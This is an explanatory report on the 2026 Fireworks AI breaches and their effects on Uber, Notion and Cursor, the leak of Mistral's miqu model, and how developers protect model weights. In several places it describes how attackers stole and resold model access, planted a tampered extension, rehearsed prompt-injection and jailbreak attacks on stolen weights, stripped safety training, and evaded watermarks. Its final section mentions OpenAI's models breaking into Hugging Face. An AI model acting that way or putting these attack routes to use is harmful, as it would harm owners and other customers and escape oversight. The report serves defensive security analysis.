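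The second intrusion came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research and development machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day an intruder used the provider to reach those machines and run an unauthorised program, which exposed more customer data. The breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Replacing the credentials misused in early October would not necessarily have prevented this, because the intruder had found a different way in.

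Fireworks published a longer account on 9 November, 34 days after it discovered the first intrusion. By then, investigators from the security firm Palo Alto Networks had found that the first intruder also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Fireworks does not store payment card numbers, so the intruder did not get those. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) adds that the company had found no effect on its main service for running models or on two other products.

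"Incomplete models" presumably means some of a model's weight files. The correction mattered a great deal to those customers because they could revoke a stolen key but not a stolen file.

The first notice may have been accurate when Fireworks wrote it, but it was easy to misread. A customer told that there was no evidence of access to datasets could reasonably conclude that its datasets were safe, and go on believing that for about a month. A customer with an affected account that followed the rule to assume compromise would have immediately treated everything in the account as taken.

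David notes that by mid-November Fireworks had not said how the intruder first obtained its internal credentials. Until a company knows how an intruder got its credentials, it cannot rule out losing the new ones in the same way.

Three customers have traced their own incidents to Fireworks: Uber, the coding tool Cursor, and Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents. They learned of the problem at different times and shut off different things.

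| Company | When it learned | What it shut off or replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 6 October | Began containment at once; was still revoking credentials on 10 November |
| Uber | 9 October | Cut the vendor's connections the same day, then deleted or changed credentials |
| Cursor | By 29 October (exact date not public) | Disabled the key it had issued to Fireworks; by 13 November had replaced every exposed credential it had found, and then all those in its internal systems |
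| Notion | 2 November | Disconnected from Fireworks by the next morning; deleted its data there on 4 November |

### Why thieves want keys to AI models

Fireworks linked the attacks to a criminal group that sells stolen access to AI models, a trade known as LLMjacking (after large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots). A thief with a company's API key can send requests to a model and sell other people access through the same key, and the provider bills the company.

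Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Mandiant, Google's incident-response arm, describes a series of such cases from 2026. The victims included banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Greig reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. At $100,000 a day, a key that thieves start using on a Friday evening would cost its owner about $250,000 by Monday morning.

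Earlier, criminals made money from stolen cloud accounts by mining cryptocurrency on them, which ran up costs gradually. Access to a model runs up a much larger bill in a few hours, so a key that provides it is worth more to a thief. The trade has also become specialised, with some groups breaking in and collecting keys, then passing them to others who resell the access.

Many people may therefore have a stolen key by the time its owner notices. The key is no harder to revoke, because the service rejects a disabled key whoever sends it. The owner also gets a warning from the bill, which the Navy never had of John Walker's copying. But this warning comes only if the thief uses the key to run a model, because copying stored files may leave almost no trace on the bill.

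The motive fits an intruder who went straight to the environment variables of evaluation jobs, where customers kept their keys. It fits less well with some later events, such as the theft of driving licences from Uber, although a group that finds personal data can sell that too. Fireworks made the attribution itself, and Bot Mutiny could not check it. According to Claims Journal, Fireworks tied the group's activity to the early October intrusion and gave no information about who was behind the later one.

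### Uber and the login that raised no alarm

Uber had set up a cloud storage account for a vendor to work in. TechCrunch identified the vendor as Fireworks, according to Bot Mutiny. On 7 October someone used the vendor's credentials to open the account and steal images of driving licences. The stolen data included the names, addresses, birth dates and licence numbers of 149,346 people in the United States, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's License Records* (2026).

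Fireworks had found the misuse of its credentials the day before. It told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection that day. If Fireworks had warned Uber on 6 October and Uber had reacted as quickly, the intruder would probably have found the account closed. A warning that early is a lot to ask, because a company in the first hours of an investigation may not know which credentials the intruder has. Uber's intruder may also have been someone else, since David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion was behind the three customers' cases. Still, a vendor that waits to find out which customers are affected gives the intruder time to reach them. It could instead warn every customer whose credentials the compromised account could access, and apologise later to those who were unaffected.

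Uber's own security systems raised no alert because the intruder logged in with valid credentials, so the login looked like the vendor's normal work. David recommends that a company accept every key it gives a supplier only from that supplier's own network. A thief could not then use a copied key from a computer outside the network. The restriction would not stop an intruder working from inside the vendor's machines, as the one on 24 October did.

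One of Uber's precautions did work. It had created a separate storage account for the vendor, much as the Navy gave each fleet broadcast its own key, and the credentials opened none of Uber's other systems. This helped the drivers less, since that account held everything the thief wanted. Replacing the credentials also could not undo the exposure of drivers' dates of birth, which they cannot change.

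### Notion disconnected first

Notion used Fireworks to run models with public weights inside its product. It also used Fireworks for a feature called Insights, which sorted customers' conversations with Notion's AI into categories to show customers how they were using the AI.

Fireworks contacted Notion on the evening of 2 November, 27 days after it found the first intrusion and nine days after the second. Notion has not said which intrusion exposed its data. Fireworks reported that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which Notion found to be artificial conversations made for testing. Even so, Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning, and on 4 November it deleted all its data there.

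On 6 November Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have reached customer data after all. Two days later it confirmed which data they had reached, and Notion (2026) found that they included transcripts of customers' AI chats from fewer than 1% of workspaces, the separate areas that Notion gives to each customer or team. If Notion had waited for proof that customers were affected, its systems would have stayed connected to Fireworks for another three to five days. Disconnecting early caused modest disruption, since Notion had to switch off Insights and stop using Fireworks to run models.

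Deleting the data protected it from later intruders, a reasonable concern after two break-ins in a month, but could not affect any copies the intruders had already made. Deletion can also destroy the evidence a company needs to work out what it has lost. Notion avoided this problem because Fireworks could still give it the affected dataset on 8 November. Before a company deletes its files from a vendor's system after a breach, it should make sure that someone has kept a copy for the investigators.

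For most of the affected workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or where. That protects the writers' privacy, but a pasted password still works without its owner's name, and the surrounding conversation may reveal what it opens. Notion advised affected customers to treat the transcripts as exposed and to rotate any passwords or API keys they contained.

### From a storage key to a tampered extension

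The intruder went much further at Cursor, using each set of stolen credentials to obtain the next. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, describes the sequence.

Cursor makes a code editor with AI agents that write and run programs. It had given Fireworks an access key to a read-only storage area containing some records of its agents' work, known as traces. The traces were mostly from 2025 and came from users who had not switched on Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps their code and prompts out of model training. The intruder obtained the key from Fireworks and copied data from the storage area.

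The key could only read the storage area, but a small number of the traces there contained working credentials that nobody had removed. Fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had API credentials in the traces. The intruder used credentials from the traces to get into several outside software services that Cursor used. Cursor has not explained why its customers' traces contained credentials for its own tools. The most likely reason is that its engineers also use Cursor and some of the recorded sessions were theirs.

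In those tools, the intruder found archived source code, emails with customers, usage figures and summaries of some agents' conversations. The tools also contained more credentials, including some that users had sent to Cursor's support staff.

One credential from this internal data gave access to the cache of Cursor's extension marketplace. The cache stores copies of extensions, which are add-ons for a code editor, for users to download. On 29 October the intruder replaced copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension with altered ones. This extension connects the editor to Anthropic's coding agent. Neither Anthropic nor Open VSX, the public collection that supplies Cursor's marketplace, had distributed the altered version.

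Cursor offered the tampered extension from about 2:27 in the morning to 1:35 in the afternoon, Pacific time, according to Cursor's *Security notice* of the same day. At most 5,000 users downloaded it in that time. The extension sent the intruder details of each computer and tried to set up permanent access by adding the intruder's login key to the computer's list of accepted keys and opening a connection to the intruder's server. On most machines the last part failed because turning on remote login needs administrator rights, which the extension did not have. But uninstalling the extension did not remove the added key or the scripts that retried the connection about once a minute.

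The extension also collected the names of each computer's environment variables, but not their contents. Programmers often keep API keys in these variables and name them after the service, so a thief could tell from the names alone which computers were worth returning to. This would suit a group that sells access to models, but nobody has publicly established that Cursor's attackers had that aim.

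Cursor told affected users to rotate any credentials the computer could reach, and to do so from a different, trusted machine in case the intruder was still connected.

### Where a rotation would have broken the chain

The intruder needed three sets of credentials, one after another. Replacing any of them early enough would have kept the tampered extension out of the marketplace, but the deadlines for replacing them differed.

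| Credential | What it opened | Deadline for replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's key for Fireworks | The stored agent traces | Before the intruder copied the traces |
| Credentials inside the traces | Outside services used by Cursor | Before the intruder logged in to those services |
| Credential in Cursor's internal data | The cache of the extension marketplace | Before the early morning of 29 October |

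The first deadline was the hardest to meet. Cursor has not said when the intruder took the key or copied the traces. If the key was among the secrets stolen in the intrusion that Fireworks found on 6 October, the intruder had it for at least 23 days before the extension appeared. If the key was stolen in the second intrusion, the intruder had it for only five days. Cursor's account suggests that it disabled the key because of its own monitoring rather than a warning from Fireworks. Uber received its warning on 9 October. If Cursor had been warned that day, it could have closed the storage area 20 days before the attack on its marketplace, although the intruder might already have had the files.

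Once the intruder had copied the traces, disabling Fireworks's key did not protect the credentials inside them. It is better to also identify everything the stolen key could read and replace every secret found there, though many companies would stop after revoking the key they know was stolen. Searching all the files in a storage area takes longer than disabling a key, but it can be largely automated.

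Replacing the credentials in the traces offered the best chance of stopping the attack from spreading, because it did not depend on noticing a theft. Many of the credentials were probably close to a year old or older. If Cursor had replaced its own credentials on a regular schedule, the ones the intruder found would no longer have worked. The breach would still have exposed the users' code and conversations in the traces, but it would not have spread beyond the storage area.

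It is less clear whether Cursor could have met the last deadline. In its account, Cursor mentions noticing the intruder and starting to rotate credentials before it mentions the tampered extension, but it doesn't date either of the first two steps. If the events happened in that order, staff had not yet reached the marketplace credential or did not yet know the intruder had it, as with the four credentials Cloudflare missed in 2023.

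Like Hugging Face, Cursor replaced the exposed credentials first, starting with the riskiest. It then replaced every credential in its internal systems, including those with no sign of exposure. It also turned off some services that it had no evidence the intruder had touched, which temporarily interrupted parts of its product. Cursor last saw activity from the intruder on 1 November, three days after the tampered extension, and its defences blocked that activity.

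Cursor emailed the administrators of each customer team a list of the team's keys to replace. It also asked the services that had issued the keys to revoke them, because a service can do that within minutes, while a customer may not open the email for days. Revoking a key may break a customer's program before anyone there knows why, but that is usually a smaller problem than leaving a key active when a thief is known to have it.

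Cursor's official app was never at risk in this way. The company releases it from a separate system that the intruder did not enter, and the signing keys that prove an update is genuine were not stolen. With those keys, the intruder might have reached all of Cursor's users instead of the few thousand who downloaded one extension on one day.

### Old credentials in the agents' records

An AI coding agent reads files, runs commands and looks at the results, and the trace records much of this. If the agent opens a settings file containing a database password, the password becomes part of the trace. The same happens when a user pastes an API key into the conversation, or when a failed command prints one in an error message. Anyone who reads the trace then has a copy of the credential, but no inventory lists them as a holder because nobody decided to give it to them.

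Companies keep traces because they can train better agents on them. Cursor kept these for analysis and training, and shared them with Fireworks, which it used for that work. Software can remove some secrets first by recognising the formats of common API keys, but an ordinary password may look like any other word. Some secrets will remain in a large enough collection, and an intruder with a copy can take their time searching for them.

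The expired keys aboard the Pueblo were dangerous for much the same reason. In both cases, the owner relied on an earlier clean-up and learned that it was incomplete only after an adversary had the material.

But the Navy's old keys had expired, and a key card from November 1967 could decrypt only one day's messages. The credentials in Cursor's traces most likely had no expiry date, so an API key from 2025 would work until somebody disabled it. If these credentials had expired after 90 days, even one issued on the last day of 2025 would have stopped working on 31 March 2026, six months before Fireworks found its first intruder.

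That difference also made the 2026 exposure easier to repair. Cursor could have made an old credential useless at any time before the intruder tried it. The traces also still existed, unlike much of the Navy's record of its 1967 broadcasts, so Cursor could search them, identify the affected users and tell each team which keys to replace.

The rest of a trace is more like the Navy's old messages, because replacing keys cannot make it secret again once it has been stolen. It may contain a customer's unreleased code or a discussion of a security flaw that the customer has not yet fixed. A company that finds a credential in its stored traces should revoke it as well as delete it, even if there has been no break-in, because the company can rarely be sure that nobody has copied it.

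## When a model's weights leak from a customer

Fireworks AI's customers could revoke their stolen keys, but they could do nothing about the copied model files. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) described those files as incomplete sets of weights. In January 2024, someone at a customer of Mistral, a French AI company, had already posted a whole Mistral model on the internet.

### The model posted as "miqu"

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. The same day, an anonymous user posted a link to it on 4chan, a message board. According to VentureBeat, the upload included instructions to write prompts in the format that Mistral's models use. People who tried the model found it surprisingly good, and on one test it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model. Some guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

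Quantising a model means storing each weight with fewer digits, so that the model fits on a smaller computer. The "70b" in the name refers to about 70 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they would take up 140 gigabytes, but at four bits each they take up 35. The rounding makes the model somewhat worse. Within days another user had converted the posted files back to a format with more digits per weight, which is more convenient for further training. The conversion could not restore the digits lost to rounding.

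Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that the model was Mistral's. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer and described it as an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". Mistral had made it by retraining Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, to start working with a few customers quickly. Mistral finished the main part of the training on the day it released its first public model, in September 2023, so the model was about four months old when it leaked.

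Mensch did not explain how Mistral had traced the leak to that customer, but he did mention that the leaked copy was watermarked, which may be how. If Mistral had changed the weights slightly differently in each customer's copy, it could have compared the posted files with its records to see whose copy had leaked. If every copy carried the same watermark, it would have shown only that the model was Mistral's. Mistral had so few early customers that it could also have asked them.

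Mistral could have asked Hugging Face to remove the files, cut the customer off or gone to court. Mensch instead left a comment under the upload suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company apparently had no plans to have the files removed. Removing them would have made the model harder to get for people who didn't yet have it, but would not have affected the copies already downloaded.

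Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because it already gave away some of its models and had newer ones. Calling the leaked model old understated how good it was, though. According to The Decoder, in most tests it matched or beat the best model Mistral had published, and in some it beat Mistral Medium, which the company was selling at the time. A developer that depends on keeping its best model private would have lost much more.

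People also use the word "leak" when outsiders gain access to a model without copying it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic had given about 40 companies early access to Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, and someone outside the group got in. David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and that a leak was "bound to happen". As with the Navy's key cards, the risk grew with the number of people who could reach the secret. But apparently only access leaked, not the weights, so Anthropic could end the leak by disabling credentials, an option Mistral did not have.

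### Weights compared with machines and keys

Like the Pueblo's cipher machines, a model's weights are the same in every deployment, and nobody can change them quickly. NSA could keep using its machines after the capture because it had designed them on the assumption that some would be lost, and it relied on the keys for secrecy. A developer cannot reason that way about stolen weights, because the weights are what it wanted to protect.

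| | Cipher machine | Key list or card | API credential | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the same one? | Every holder of that type | Every holder on the network | Usually one customer or program | Every deployment of the model |
| How long does replacement take? | Years | Days to weeks | Minutes, if nothing breaks | Months |
| What can a thief do with it alone? | Study the design | Little, without the machine's design | Use the owner's account | Run the model |
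| Does replacing it stop the thief? | Not needed | Yes, for later messages | Yes | No |

A captured KW-7 cannot read new messages without a current key list, but a stolen model needs no key. It still works a year after the theft, whatever the developer orders its customers to do. A model whose weights must stay secret therefore fails Kerckhoffs's second requirement, that a system should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.

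Stolen weights also resemble the messages the Navy sent in November 1967, since the owner cannot withdraw either. But most of those messages lost their value within days or weeks, and a reader could learn from each only what it contained, whereas anyone who has a model can keep using it to answer new questions. Weights are also much easier to pass on than a cipher machine. North Korea probably had enough parts for one working KWR-37, while anyone who downloaded miqu could make as many copies as they had storage for.

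In one respect, a theft of weights is less serious than the loss of a shared key. The keys aboard the Pueblo could be used to read messages between other ships and stations. Other customers' conversations with a model are stored separately from its weights, so they stay private unless the thief also took credentials or uses the copy to work out an attack on those customers.

### What a developer can replace

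A thief who copies a model from a customer's or host's machine will often find other secrets there. The developer can replace most of these secrets, and each replacement helps someone, but replacing them doesn't stop the thief from using the copied model.

| Part | What replacing it achieves | What the thief keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials stored with the model | Closes the way into other systems, including the storage that holds newer models | Everything already copied |
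| Keys that encrypt the weight files | Protects encrypted files that the thief cannot yet open | Any weights already decrypted |
| Signing keys | Stops the thief from passing off altered files as genuine | The copy |
| Separate safety filters | Makes attacks rehearsed on the old filter less reliable | A copy that runs with no filter |
| Watermark secrets | Stops the thief from forging or erasing the mark in new text | A copy that produces unmarked text |
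| The model, through a successor | Removes the stolen weights from every other deployment | A working but ageing model |

The company should replace the credentials first because a thief may use them to commit a second and worse theft. Even after losing last year's model, the company can still keep the thief from stealing this year's.

Signing keys often don't need replacing after a customer leak. A developer signs a weight file with a private key, and each deployment uses the matching public key to check that nobody has altered the file. A customer's machine holds only the public key, so a thief who copies it can't forge a signature. If an intruder has reached the developer's signing system, though, the developer must get every deployment to accept a new public key and reject the old one. Until a deployment does so, it may install a tampered model, just as Cursor's users installed a tampered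 extension.

Safety filters are smaller models that check requests and answers for dangerous content. A thief can run the stolen model without them, so a new filter protects only the legitimate deployments. It matters most if the thief also took the old filter and can practise getting past it. Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but this offers little more protection, because someone who has the weights can train the habit away. Of everything on the list that affects how a model behaves, a filter comes closest to a key, because it is small, separate and fairly quick to change. But unlike a new key, which has nothing in common with the old one, a new filter trained on similar examples will probably make some of the same mistakes.

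A watermark in a model's text depends on a secret number. In one common design, the number determines which half of the vocabulary the software slightly favours when choosing each word. Ordinary text uses favoured words about half the time, so a 200-word passage contains about 100 of them. If watermarked text uses them 70% of the time, a passage of that length contains about 140. Chance alone typically moves the count by √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A count of 140 is nearly six times that far from 100, so the developer can be almost certain where the text came from. A thief with the secret number can edit text until the count looks normal, or frame the developer by writing text that carries the mark. After a theft, the developer should use a new number for new text and keep the old one to recognise older text. Usually, though, separate software adds this watermark as the model runs, and the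 thief can run the model without it.

Marks hidden in the weights, like the one Mistral may have used, can identify the customer whose copy leaked. That may deter a careless employee, but it is less likely to deter an outside intruder, because the mark identifies only the customer the intruder stole from. Two customers can also compare their copies to find where the weights differ, then obscure the mark.

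The only way to replace leaked weights is to release a successor model, which developers now do quickly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and of the better Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. The Navy took a little under half that time to replace the last of the Pueblo's reserve material. But a successor released so soon may be built from the old model and share some of its weaknesses, and a customer that runs the old model on its own machines may put off switching for years.

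### Encrypted weights and the chip that asks for the key

A developer can send a model to a host in encrypted form and release the key only to a machine that proves it will keep the weights secret. Engineers call this proof hardware attestation. The details vary between chips, but the exchange generally goes like this:

1. The developer generates a random key, encrypts the weight file with it and sends the file to the host. The key stays on the developer's own server.
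2. When the host starts the model, the processor sets aside an area of memory that the host's staff and operating system cannot read. It calculates a fingerprint of the software in that area, a short number that would change if anyone altered the software.
3. The developer's server sends a random number that it has never used before. The processor puts this number in a report with the fingerprint and a newly created public key, and signs the report with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
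4. The developer's server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches software the developer has approved. It also checks the random number, which shows that nobody is replaying an old report.
5. If everything matches, the server encrypts the file key with the public key from the report and sends it back. Only software inside the protected area can open it.
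6. That software decrypts the weights and runs the model. If specialised AI chips do the calculating, they need protected memory and a report of their own.

The protected area loses its contents when the machine restarts, so the deployment has to request the key again. The developer can refuse, and it can also require a new request every day, which closely resembles a cryptoperiod. If an intruder breaks into one host, the developer can stop answering that host's requests while other customers' deployments keep running.

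If Mistral had distributed its model this way, a customer's employee who copied the file from a disk would have posted about 35 gigabytes of meaningless digits. But each customer would have needed suitable chips, and Mistral was in a hurry to start.

How much a new key helps after a theft depends on what the thief has. If the thief took only the encrypted file, the developer can destroy the old key, and the file will stay unreadable. If the thief took only the key, the developer has to encrypt the weights again under a new one and remove the old files before the thief reaches any of them. A thief with both can decrypt the file on a machine that never contacts the developer. A thief who copied the decrypted weights from a deployment doesn't need the key.

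Changing the key does not disable weights that have already been decrypted, because running the model does not require the key. A KW-37 used its key on every message, so a receiver without that day's key card produced nonsense. A computer running a model uses the file key once, to decrypt the weights before it starts. Suppose one of the weights is 0.25. The encrypted file hides that number, and the key recovers it. From then on, the computer multiplies by 0.25 whenever the calculation requires it, even if the developer has since changed, revoked or destroyed the key. Film studios had the same problem with discs that stayed readable after AACS LA revoked the keys.

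Unencrypted weights can still leak in several ways. The approved software may have a flaw that lets an intruder read the protected memory from inside. The developer's own staff and training systems also work with unencrypted weights, which attestation at a customer's site doesn't protect. Someone with physical possession of a server may also extract the chip's built-in secret and use it to sign false reports, so that the developer's server sends the key to an ordinary computer. If every chip has its own secret, the developer can at least reject that one chip afterwards, as AACS LA could have done with a single copy of WinDVD if each copy had had its own keys.

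A developer could get some of the protection that a daily key gives a cipher machine, though less reliably, by keeping part of the model on its own servers. The customer's machine would do most of the calculation, send the intermediate result to the developer and receive the rest of the answer. A stolen copy would be harder to use without the developer's part, and the developer could cut off any customer at any time. But the machines would have to exchange data for roughly every word of an answer, and many customers run a model themselves to avoid depending on an outside connection. A capable thief might also train a substitute for the missing part for far less than it costs to train a whole model.

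### Practising on a private copy

A thief who copies a model from one customer can use it to attack the other customers, even if the thief has no interest in running it for profit. A company that offers a model through an API can record requests, limit their number and close suspicious accounts. On a private copy, the thief can try as many inputs as the hardware allows without anyone seeing the failures. The thief can also watch the model's internal calculations, which makes weaknesses easier to find than by looking at answers alone.

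A simple calculation shows how much an attacker gains by testing privately on a stolen copy. Suppose it takes 10,000 attempts to find an input that makes the model misbehave, and the provider notices one hostile request in every 1,000. If the attacker makes every attempt through the API, the chance of going unnoticed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If the attacker uses the stolen copy and sends only the successful input through the API, the chance is 99.9%. Real detection isn't independent from one request to the next, but the advantage would remain large under plausible assumptions.

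A chatbot that misbehaves may produce a harmful answer, but an AI agent can also read email, open files and use its owner's credentials. An attacker who hides the right instructions in a web page or a message may be able to make the agent act against its owner. The same attack may then work on thousands of other customers' agents that run the same model.

How well such attacks carry over depends mainly on how similar the deployments are. Two computers that run the same weights on the same text, with the same settings, will calculate almost exactly the same thing. But a customer's deployment usually adds its own instructions, filters and tools, and may use quantised weights, so an attack that works on the stolen weights alone can fail in practice. A model that a customer has trained further differs from the stolen one, and a successor usually differs more, but either may still have a given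 weakness, so the developer has to test for it.

The developer still has the weights too, so it can search for the same weaknesses as the thief, train the model to resist them, and tell customers which permissions to take away from their agents in the meantime. It has to find most of the weaknesses, while the thief needs only one, but it knows how it trained the model and can ship a correction to every deployment it runs itself. It depends on customers who run their own copies to install the correction, as the Navy depended on every radio room to put away the old list.

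Anyone who uses a model with public weights faces this risk from the first day, since any attacker can download the model and practise on it. Many businesses accept the risk, and they can do so safely if they limit what the model may do and check its actions with something other than the model, so that their security does not depend on the weights being secret. A developer could build its private deployments the same way. Their security would then follow Kerckhoffs's principle, although the value of the model itself would still depend on keeping the weights secret.

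### How long a stolen copy stays ahead

A stolen model is most useful to a thief while it is better than any model the thief could download legally. The lag between closed models and open-weight models, whose weights are public, therefore gives a rough idea of how long that advantage lasts.

Raschka measured the gap between open-weight and closed models with an index that combines the results of many tests on one scale. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score and the open-weight model's release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind by this measure, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Amazon's Ergo 175. The best open-weight model in early December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model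 had come out.

A thief who copied Claude Fable 5.1 on the day it came out would thus have been ahead of open-weight models for 64 days. With Fable 5, the lead could have lasted up to 148 days, from its release on 9 June to 4 November. Fable 5 scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lead had certainly ended by then, but an earlier open-weight model may have caught up sooner. A later theft would have given a shorter lead, about 34 days for someone who took Fable 5.1 a month after its release.

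Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap for cybersecurity at six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind that estimate. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

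The measured gap also depends on the kind of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of test questions and finds that open models are four to six months behind on the public sets, but eight to ten months behind on sets whose questions are private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so those sets may understate the gap. The private sets come closer to measuring how well a model does real work, which is what a thief would care about. A reasonable guess is that a model stolen soon after release would give the thief an advantage of two to ten months over open models, with the longer end more likely for hacking.

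Even that range is based on how quickly open-weight developers caught up in the past. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's index, and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. His figures show when a closed model first reached 337, but nobody knows how long open-weight developers will take to reach 368. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. A thief who took one of those would start with a longer lead.

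The lead is also only one measure of the harm. A rival developer that steals a model can study it and use it to train its own models, and it keeps that benefit after the stolen model is out of date. Other deployments remain in danger until every customer stops using those weights. If the model can help someone do serious damage, it can still do so after a better one becomes available for download. But a thief without the hardware to run a very large model may only be able to sell it to another criminal.

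The gap might also be wider if open-weight developers did not train on data from closed models. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) write in a joint advisory on Chinese AI companies that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the predecessor of the model at the top of Raschka's list. If American companies prevented this, a stolen copy of a closed model would probably keep its advantage for longer.

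### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. AI companies routinely do it with their own models, to make a small model that behaves like a large one. A competitor with a working account can also distill somebody else's model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes campaigns involving millions of requests.

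The competitor never sees the weights, so its imitation will differ from the original in many ways, and attacks rehearsed on the imitation are less likely to work on the original. But the competitor doesn't have to break into anything, and it can choose which abilities to copy, such as programming or step-by-step reasoning.

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each disclosed such campaigns against their models. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so no single account needs to look unusual.

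Anthropic closed the accounts it found, but Just Security reports that others replaced them within hours. The distillation campaigns went through commercial proxy services, which buy access in bulk and pass along other people's requests. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated ones to hide the pattern.

When the company revokes one of these credentials, the service immediately rejects the closed account. This doesn't stop the campaign, because the company sells new credentials to the public. The Soviet Union needed John Walker to get the Navy's new key lists, but the people running a distillation campaign can sign up again under another name.

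In their September 2026 advisory, NSA and its partner agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, since at least late 2024. The companies reached the models directly, through cloud providers, through resellers that strip out information about the user, and through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". When a provider blocked one route, their software automatically switched to another. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

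The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. This is plausible. Billions of tokens are few next to the trillions that a large model typically reads in training, but a developer can use good answers at the end of training, when relatively few examples have a large effect. Some of the details are doubtful, however. The agencies say DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, long after the first version of R1. The agencies may have meant later versions, but then their dates are wrong.

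Besides closing accounts, the agencies recommend that AI companies look for telltale patterns, such as a new account that immediately uses its maximum allowance, or a personal subscription with the traffic of a large business. They also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected extractors, to make the data less useful for training. An extractor that doesn't notice the change has no reason to switch accounts, as it would after a ban. But the agencies also report that the Chinese companies check the quality of the answers to detect such measures. Changing answers could also harm honest customers. If a company with a million legitimate accounts wrongly suspected one in 1,000, it would be giving worse answers to 1,000 paying customers without telling them.

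The third recommendation is that AI developers, cloud providers and resellers share information. An extractor that can switch routes automatically loses little when one company blocks it, so the companies have to recognise the same customer on every route and act at about the same time. The Navy could order all the holders of a key to act together, but AI companies and resellers compete with one another, and a reseller earns money from the traffic it would have to refuse.

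## What developers and the law require after a theft

The Navy had long had procedures for lost keys, so the day after the Pueblo's capture it could order every holder of the ship's machine keys to stop using them. AI developers also prepare for theft, but most of what they publish is about preventing it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which describes weight security as measures "to prevent model weight access by unauthorized actors".

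### What the developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in effect since July, recommends that a developer of a dangerous model be able to make a strong argument that theft of the weights would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. For the most capable models, this probably means security roughly equal to SL4, the fourth of five levels that the research organisation RAND defined in 2024. SL4 should withstand the routine operations of the most capable state hackers.

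The policy's main commitments do not include any particular step after a theft. A theft would not oblige Anthropic to publish a risk report early. The company issues these reports every three to six months, and adds an analysis in between only when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that a model in internal use poses much greater risks than earlier ones.

Anthropic says that a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, covers how it protects weights and responds to safety incidents. On its page about the scaling policy, Anthropic (2026) also lists non-binding security plans from October 2024. They include automatic detection of access to the weights, playbooks for investigating alerts, and decoy weight files that would reveal an intruder who opened them. These measures would help Anthropic notice a theft, which the Navy failed to do with John Walker, but they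 do not cover what customers should change afterward.

OpenAI has published more about its response. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says the company has separate internal plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. Its response teams work out the cause and extent of an incident, contain it if necessary and later fix the underlying problem. The company also considers whether it must report the incident and whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". Warning customers would presumably count as such outreach, which leaves the decision to OpenAI.

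OpenAI may yet make firmer commitments. In August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face, it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, its main safety document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

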